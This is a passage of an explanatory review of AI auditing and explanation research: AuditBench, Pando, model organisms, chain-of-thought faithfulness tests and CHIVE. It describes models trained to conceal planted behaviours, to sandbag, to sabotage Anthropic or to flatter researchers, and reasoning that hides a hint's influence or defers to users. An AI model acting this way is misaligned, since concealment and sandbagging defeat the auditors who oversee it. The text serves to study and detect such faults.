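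The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with plain chat. The best black-box tool, which had a helper model write many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in one of the easier classes of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average in harder classes.

The differences between classes were larger than most differences between tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, but only 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. In the hardest class, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

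White-box tools did help with some behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. Using only plain chat, the auditing agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in eight, because active features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With an activation oracle it found the behaviour in 14. But two black-box tools reached 15, so reading the activations wasn't necessary here.

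No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. The most useful tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. Because many users in its training data came from Anthropic, the model produced users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated such users with how it treated others. This worked in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained one.

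An agent can't identify a behaviour that it never triggers, and searching for the right prompt takes a lot of effort. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to avoid that search. Fine-tuning a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers revealed hidden behaviours in controlled settings, even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them. It is still unclear how well this works compared with other auditing methods.

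### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour, without requiring an agent to use the tool. Several tools that did well on this test did little to help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and found a few causes for it.

One tool let the agent continue raw text outside the chat format, which can expose what a model trained on documents has learned. The agent never used it in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. An automated version that generated many such texts did much better.

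Tools can also distract the agent. One white-box tool adds an "honesty" direction to the model's activations. The resulting outputs often described faults that the model didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. On document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, the agent's success rate was 11 points lower with this tool than with plain chat.

The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when the evidence was clear. One model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and a tool's summaries described exactly that, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. It is much easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to think of the behaviour in the first place.

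A stronger investigator would probably make better use of the same tools, so today's models could score above 58.0%. The gap also affects how to read claims about new tools. A researcher who knows the planted answer can immediately spot the relevant feature in a list, but that is weak evidence that an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have picked it out.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

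AuditBench measures how often an agent misses a planted behaviour, but it hardly measures false alarms. The agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the agent is never tested on a model without one. In practice, a bank that receives ten accusations from an auditor, only one of them true, must still do most of the work of finding the true one.

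The problem is visible in the adapters that Shenoy and colleagues developed. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours and then a single small add-on that makes each of them describe its own behaviour. Attached to AuditBench models, which it had never encountered in training, the add-on raised the agent's success to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. (These figures apparently predate a correction to AuditBench, so they aren't comparable with the 58.0% above.)

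The add-on also produced many false reports, often describing behaviours from its own training set. On the two models from the British sandbagging game, 33.0% of its responses described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its responses on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, only about 19% of the responses describing sandbagging would come from a model that did. The add-on could still help an auditor decide where to look. In a copy of the model from the 2025 game, it revealed 16 of 52 known behaviours but never the objective behind them.

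Testing for false alarms requires models with nothing planted in them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the benign ones. The task was easier because the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Two benign models are also too few to establish an error rate, since an audit that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

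### The elicitation confounder

An investigator with a white-box tool may find a planted bias that an investigator without one misses, even if the tool extracted nothing new from the model's internals. The tool may only have suggested a question that the model would have answered for anyone who asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and derives a limit on how much a white-box tool can add to what an investigator could learn without it.

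Let D be the decisions that the investigator has already seen the model make, V the model's own explanation and W the output of the white-box tool. X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no decision on it. Acc\*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y from D, V and X, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the best accuracy when W is also available. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

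The term under the root, I(Y; W | D, V, X), is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the tool's output adds nothing about the decision, this term is zero and the best possible accuracy stays the same.

A standard argument limits how much a tool's output can improve guesses on a yes-or-no question. Someone who thinks that "yes" has probability p will guess correctly with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If the tool's output changes p to p′, the chance of a correct guess rises by at most |p′ − p|. Pinsker's inequality, averaged over the possible outputs, shows that the average change is at most the square root of half the information gained, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 0.01 nats, accuracy can rise by at most about 7 percentage points. The limit is loose for large amounts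 of information. A tool that settles an even-odds decision provides 0.69 nats, for which the formula gives a limit of 59 points, although the real gain is 50.

The formula describes a perfect predictor. A real investigator can benefit from a tool that adds no information, perhaps because it draws attention to a pattern already visible in D. An investigator can also fail to use information the tool provides, as in AuditBench. A fair test therefore has to control for what the investigator could have learned from the model's answers and explanations alone.

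### Pando: models with true, false and missing explanations

Zhong and colleagues built such a test from decisions much like the bank's. Each model reads ten named fields and answers yes or no, for instance on whether to buy a car. A randomly generated decision tree determines the right answer. A tree of depth one checks a single field, such as the price, while deeper trees check up to four fields, with different thresholds on different branches. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, until it gave the same answer as its tree on more than 95% of test inputs.

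Some of the models also learned to give a true reason for each answer. Others learned to give a false reason that named only fields outside the tree, like a refusal letter that cites debt when the model used the postcode. A third group had no training in giving reasons. Training 20 models for each combination of depth, explanation type and scenario gave 20 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 models.

The investigator received ten of a model's decisions and, in most conditions, one other source of information about those cases. A language model inferred a rule from this, and another applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions on these inputs that the rule predicted correctly.

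| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

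When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked best. When they were false or missing, the two input-attribution methods worked best, with gains of about 3 to 5 points over the baseline of the ten decisions alone. One method used gradients, which estimate how much a small change to a field would affect the answer, and the other used relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. Both also beat the baseline when the explanations were true. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition.

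A gain of 3 to 5 points is modest. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that didn't look inside the model or use a language model. It generated many decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to the gradient methods. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, the correct type of rule, but its results show how much a method can learn from ten examples by using them well.

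The gradient methods did better at identifying which fields mattered. Without trained explanations, relevance patching raised the investigator's F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. This score falls if the investigator omits a relevant field or adds an irrelevant one. Predictions improved less because the investigator also had to work out the thresholds. At depth four, where the rule has 15 branching points, no method predicted more than 61% of decisions correctly. The score for naming fields is arguably more relevant to the refused applicant, who wants to know whether the model used her postcode and doesn't need the exact rule.

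To examine why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues measured what determined the importance that each tool assigned to a field in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether the field belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, after allowing for which field it was and what value it had. It explained a further 2% for the logit lens, a tool that converts activations into words, while the identity of the field explained 47%. So the logit lens mostly showed that the model had read a form with certain fields, a weakness that probes share.

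An automated research agent tried 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points. Pando is limited in that its models are small and the investigator couldn't choose which cases to ask about. A real auditor with access to the bank's model could test pairs of forms that differ only in the postcode.

### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

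AuditBench's hardest and easiest classes had the same 14 behaviours, which suggests that the training method affects how well tools work. But some of its models showed their behaviours more often than others, which makes those behaviours easier to catch. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it at similar rates.

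They trained 61 such models, plus 96 "students" that each learned a quirk by imitating the output of another model, the "teacher". Each student had a different base model from its teacher, so the quirk couldn't pass between them in the hidden way that a preference for owls had passed through lists of numbers. An investigator then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Identified with activation oracles |
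|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Student of a conversation-trained model | 28.9% |
| Student of a document-trained model | 21.7% |
| Student of a preference-trained model | 5.6% |

Preference training (DPO) teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The 10.8% figure is for models in which the team altered part of the developer's original data for this stage, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. This is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice than a separate round of training on a single quirk. Quirks were harder to find in students than in directly trained models, at 16.3% on average, perhaps because the students never saw the unnatural texts used to train their teachers.

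The same tool could look fairly good or almost useless depending on which of these methods was used to build the benchmark. The results don't point to a simple correction. Some researchers had hoped to make model organisms more realistic by mixing unrelated text into the training data. In eight comparisons, this made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between base models. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the results.

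The tools also did best when they could compare the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted. An auditor of a leading commercial model often has no such copy, but the bank does if it kept the base model it fine-tuned. Comparing the two models could help reveal a bias that came from the bank's old files, but would be much less useful for a bias the base model already had.

### Side effects of planting

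Training a model to show one behaviour can damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested models from Pando and *The Model Organism Lottery* for such damage. The Pando models reached 86% of the original Gemma model's score on a standard test of chat quality. Their written reasoning scored 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled Gemma's, where 100% means that a judge couldn't tell the two apart. When Wang and colleagues used preference training to plant the same decision trees, both scores recovered significantly.

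The damage appears to affect some tools' results. Among 19 models from the *Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). In Pando, too, the logit lens improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most after retraining.

This finding appears to conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' result that quirks planted in a more realistic way are harder to find. This may be partly because the two results come mostly from different tools. The realistic versions were consistently hard to find with activation oracles and steering, but the Italian food quirk was an exception with the logit lens. "Realistic" can also mean either that a model acquired the quirk in a natural way or only that it remained a competent chatbot afterwards.

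Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggest there is no general rule. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose chat model, to show biases on medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. The Jacobian lens, the logit lens's successor, revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models with better chat quality. Access to internals helped with audits for the racial bias, but one white-box tool made audits for an age bias worse. Chat-only audits succeeded more often when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. These are all correlations, so they don't establish that damage to the model caused the differences.

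To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend preference training, then averaging the new weights with the old: W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁, where W₀ is the original weights and W₁ the fine-tuned ones. In one model, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the planted bias as strong as before. Reducing q further restored more of the model's medical accuracy but eventually weakened the bias.

Other side effects are easy to overlook. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that many narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question again, including questions about AI safety, whereas leading commercial models rarely do. AuditBench's developers found that a data error had taught many of their models to continue a conversation by writing the user's next message. In the worst case, this happened in 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts. An investigator could therefore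 have noticed something odd about these models that was unrelated to the planted behaviour. The developers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because they can leave something conspicuous in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which found no benefit from three white-box tools on naturally occurring behaviours, gives the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator can list the concepts that are active just before the model answers and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the input, such as an applicant's district. Finding the district in the activations wouldn't be suspicious, and lists of active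 concepts rarely show whether it affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on planted behaviours, which are a simple and favourable setting, is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is reasonable for tools that failed across many kinds of model organism, but less convincing for a tool tested on only one kind, because planting a behaviour can damage the model in ways that hide the behaviour as well as expose it. The logit lens did worse on some models that had lost general ability, so its poor results in Pando may partly reflect the models' training.

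Success is harder to generalise to other models. Finding a planted behaviour shows that a tool can work, which a plausible feature label does not. But the tool's success rate applies only to the mix of behaviours and training methods tested, and nobody knows which mix resembles the faults of a commercial model.

The bank could narrow this gap by planting a bias against one district in copies of its own model. It should use several training methods and strengths of bias, include untouched copies, and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. The bank could then measure how often the auditors miss the bias and how often they report it in an untouched copy. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that its real model has such a bias. If the auditors catch 58% of biased copies and raise no false alarms, a report of no bias in the real model lowers that chance to about 4.5%.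 If they catch only 22%, as in AuditBench's hardest class, it falls to 8%. Even these figures assume that a bias learned from years of old loan files is as easy to find as one planted for a test.

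## Counterfactual tests of explanations: would the stated cause have changed the answer?

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know its true cause and can check an explanation against it. The true cause of an ordinary refusal isn't known in advance, but anyone who can query the bank's model can still test the reason given in the letter by lowering the applicant's debts on the form and running the model again to see whether the decision changes.

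Counterfactual simulatability extends the idea from one edit to many. An observer sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the model's answers to edited versions of the input. The explanation is good if it makes these predictions more accurate. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations on generality (whether they support predictions about other inputs) and precision (whether those predictions are right). "The application was weak" supports almost no predictions about other applicants, while "Debts above 43% of income lead to refusal" supports many. The precision of the second explanation depends on whether the model does refuse, for example, an applicant at 50%.

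### Scores for the parts of an input

Many explanations of a single decision give each part of the input a score. A plain gradient measures how fast the output changes as one field changes. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear formula to the results and uses its coefficients as scores. SHAP estimates each field's Shapley value. LIME and SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023), while gradient methods compute derivatives of the model itself.

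These methods often disagree about the same prediction because they measure different things. Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 1. An applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $30,000 scores 6 − 6 = 0, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant earns $80,000, also owes $30,000 and scores 2.

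| What the method measures | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per extra $10,000 (gradient) | +1 | −2 |
| Effect of her figure compared with the average applicant's (SHAP) | −2 | 0 |

Debt matters more than income according to the gradient, but SHAP gives debt zero importance because hers is average. Both calculations are correct. If she had owed $20,000, she would have scored 2 and got the loan, so the letter's reason passes the counterfactual test. But she would also have got the loan if she had earned $80,000. A reason can pass the test without being the only one, or the one that sets her apart from successful applicants.

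*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the same problem in a regression model with known effects. Plain gradients gave nearly the same score to a feature with a linear effect, whatever the feature's value, so they measured how sensitive the output was to the feature rather than how much the feature contributed to it.

The disagreements can be large. On images, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but only 0.001 between two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The comparison isn't quite even, because LIME and SHAP scored large patches of each image while the gradient methods scored single pixels. Studies also conflict on which methods agree best on text, since *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement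 between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) got the opposite result from the 2022 study.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements between methods are uninformative. Two methods should be expected to agree only if they explain the same output, start from the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. Different rankings from repeated runs of one method with fixed settings are more worrying. Some conflict is also unavoidable, because no method can have every property researchers have wanted.

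A deletion test checks the scores by blanking out the highest-scoring fields and comparing the change in the model's output with the change from blanking out random ones. A randomisation test replaces some or all of the model's weights with random numbers and recomputes the scores. If the scores barely change, as happened with some maps of important pixels, they can't depend much on what the model learned.

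Deletion tests have their own problems. A form without an income may look unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the blank field itself rather than to the loss of information about income. Redundant fields are also a problem. If the employer's address reveals the same district as the postcode, the refusal can remain when the postcode is deleted, so an explanation that names only the postcode fails the test. The same explanation would pass a test that keeps the postcode, blanks the other fields and checks that the refusal remains. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that published criteria can rank the same two explanations differently, and concludes that choosing a criterion is not a neutral decision about measurement.

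Recent intervention tests give mixed results. In Pando, gradient-based scores helped an investigator name the fields that mattered. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to sparse-autoencoder features instead of input fields, then steered a model with each of 116 features. SHAP's importance scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effect and did not reliably indicate its direction.

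### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The planted-hint test checks whether this reasoning mentions a hint that demonstrably changed the answer.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to B.
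4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that hints changed models' answers even though their reasoning never mentioned the hints. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

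Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. The refused applicant receives only the letter, so they would miss an acknowledgement that appears only in the reasoning.

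The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automated methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. A switch in a single pair of runs may also be due to chance because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, both answers and explanations vary between runs.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models make fewer of the errors that the tests rely on. One response is to put the hint where an assistant would find it in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Each hint was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result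 of a tool call, which is how an assistant receives files it has looked up.

When an answer matched the preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. In every model, this decision appeared less often for raw material than for summaries, and less often for clues from tools than for those in the message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

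Part of the gap could come from models that made no use of what the tool returned, rather than from concealment. Each scenario appeared with two opposite preferences, and answers matched the given preference 43–58% of the time, about what a model would score if it ignored the clue and picked a side. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had stayed uncommitted without a clue, which helps but does not rule out this explanation.

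A hint test also misses other kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. The models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They also reworded the reasoning to check whether its exact phrasing carried hidden information, and found little sign that it did.

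*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends combining all these tests, and found that no leading developer had reported such a suite by mid-October 2026. In the partial results available, Anthropic's more powerful models have scored better on its tests for unfaithful reasoning, while OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. The companies use different tests, so these results don't show whose models are more faithful.

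### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures what an explanation adds instead of looking for omissions. It covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two recorded features. Five other language models predict the answer to the second case, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

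(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, and the score is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Such cases look like hidden bias. In an income-prediction task, however, changes in education and occupation misled the predictors more often than changes in race or sex, so most failures there may reflect the difficulty of describing a complicated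 judgement.

### Training models to admit influences

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns the prediction test into a training method. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to an edited question. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the prediction fails, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be more informative, and successful rewrites become training examples.

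In tests with planted hints, this training added 35 points to a score that combines detections and false alarms. On one dataset, a monitor reading the reasoning caught 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. In one case, a user asked whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and suggested that she wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning but gave only moral grounds for agreeing with it. After training, it first concluded in its reasoning that she was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The method trains the model to disclose when it defers to users, but doesn't stop it from deferring.

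On more general edits, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the gain was only 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it came from the model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and general edits. On hints that an answer was wrong, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% on hints that an answer was right. A developer could therefore report a high hint score for a model that has mainly learned to recognise and mention one kind of hint.

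### CHIVE: causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, released in August 2026, to run counterfactual tests on behaviour that arises without a planted cue. It has four stages.

1. Sample: run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen: another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
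3. Investigate: an agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: a judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The evaluation data keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation examined an error that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made in interpreting code. A function called randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

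Other edits narrowed down the cause. Naming the parameters "upper" and "lower" produced the error about 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding program made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%. Gemma was evidently relying on names that suggested a range instead of following the calculation. An investigation like this costs $1–2.

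CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had earlier found unfaithful reasoning without hints by looking for contradictions, such as a model arguing "yes" to two opposite questions.

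Karvonen and colleagues score predictions against the measured effects of the edits rather than against CHIVE's written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each claim in the evaluation is a prediction that a particular edit will change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between limits the effect of noise, since a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points with 30 responses.

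### Three tools that added nothing

The team used these claims to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. An agent read Gemma's transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given one of these tools, it could also query Gemma's activations up to five times. The table gives the chance that the agent gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing.

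| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B or when the team allowed more queries.

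The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link for only three (0.6%). Vaguer clues were common but mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the transcript.

Some clues misled the agent. When asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

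The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods such as activation patching because intervening is close to running the experiment that the agent is supposed to predict. The result is evidence against inferring causes from descriptions of activations, but it does not show how well patching would have worked.

### Models that predict themselves

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, on roughly 40,000 examples each, to predict from their own transcripts whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, including on prompts from a different source.

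The models also improved on hint tests, which the training hadn't targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time it was asked whether removing the user's opinion would have changed its answer. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, still answered "yes" too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

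The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about one model's behaviour, then did the same with data about the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so these results don't show that the models learned to inspect themselves. If the finding holds more widely, an auditor could train a separate predictor instead of relying on the model's account of itself.

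Other evidence, including the results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, suggests that models do have some advantage. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour often described their own current behaviour more accurately than the old behaviour. Simple imitation would have produced the opposite result. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data when the behaviours are so varied.

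Training the models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong, so they helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. Without training, the models' explanations did not help predictors. This seems to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but the tasks differ. The models in that paper classified neat tables of facts, which are closer to a mortgage form than the open-ended conversations from which CHIVE selects strange behaviour.

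*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead trains for agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and its actual behaviour in a separate conversation. Agreement alone is an ambiguous goal, because a model can reach it by changing its behaviour to fit the description. That change might be welcome if the description is a fair lending policy, but the description would not explain the decisions the model had already made.

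### Causes outside the prompt and effects below the threshold

Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about how edits to the input change behaviour. Such a claim doesn't cover the model's internal computation or training data. Renaming max and min shows that the names caused Gemma's error, but not which layers used them or which programs in the training data led it to associate them with a range.

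The evaluation also stands in for harder problems. Anyone who can query a model can run these edits directly, so they don't need to predict the results. Explanations would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example when someone wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Explanations that fail on the easier cases are less likely to work on these harder ones, though success on the easier cases wouldn't guarantee much.

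CHIVE's thresholds are also better suited to detecting large effects. The study of loan decisions and religion found an average difference of 3.7 percentage points. If that average came from small shifts on many individual forms, CHIVE would count each shift as no effect. To find a bias of that size, the bank would have to compare approval rates across thousands of paired applications instead of explaining single refusals.

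## Experiments with people: do explanations help them judge when a model is wrong?

Many of the prediction tests above used language models as observers. Loan officers, doctors and refused applicants, who receive explanations in practice, may read them differently. An explanation could let an observer predict a model's next answer and still persuade a loan officer to accept a bad refusal.

Experiments with people measure four main outcomes: whether participants like or trust an explanation, and whether it helps them predict the model's output, spot its errors, or make better decisions. Some studies measure these outcomes separately. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants look for an error that researchers have inserted into a model's reasoning, and separately rate how far they would rely on that reasoning. Ratings alone can be misleading.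 *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, even though a citation doesn't make an answer correct.

### Trusting more and deciding worse

Reliance on a model is appropriate when a person accepts its right advice and rejects its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model gives the right recommendation for 80 of them. The officer can only approve or refuse each application, so rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. The numbers below are invented.

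| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Accepts wrong advice (20 cases) | 8 | 16 |
| Accepts advice in total | 80 | 92 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanations make the officer trust the model more but decide less accurately, because they prevent four cases of underreliance and add eight of overreliance. The officer's review no longer increases the number of correct decisions, since accepting every recommendation unread would also give 80.

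With a more accurate model, the same change in behaviour would look like a success. If the model were right in 95 cases and the officer accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the expected number of correct decisions from 88.5 to about 91. But the officer would still be worse at catching errors with explanations than without them, and the model alone would get 95 right. Researchers therefore have to report results separately for the cases where the model is wrong to tell whether explanations improve someone's judgement.

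### Predicting the model's output

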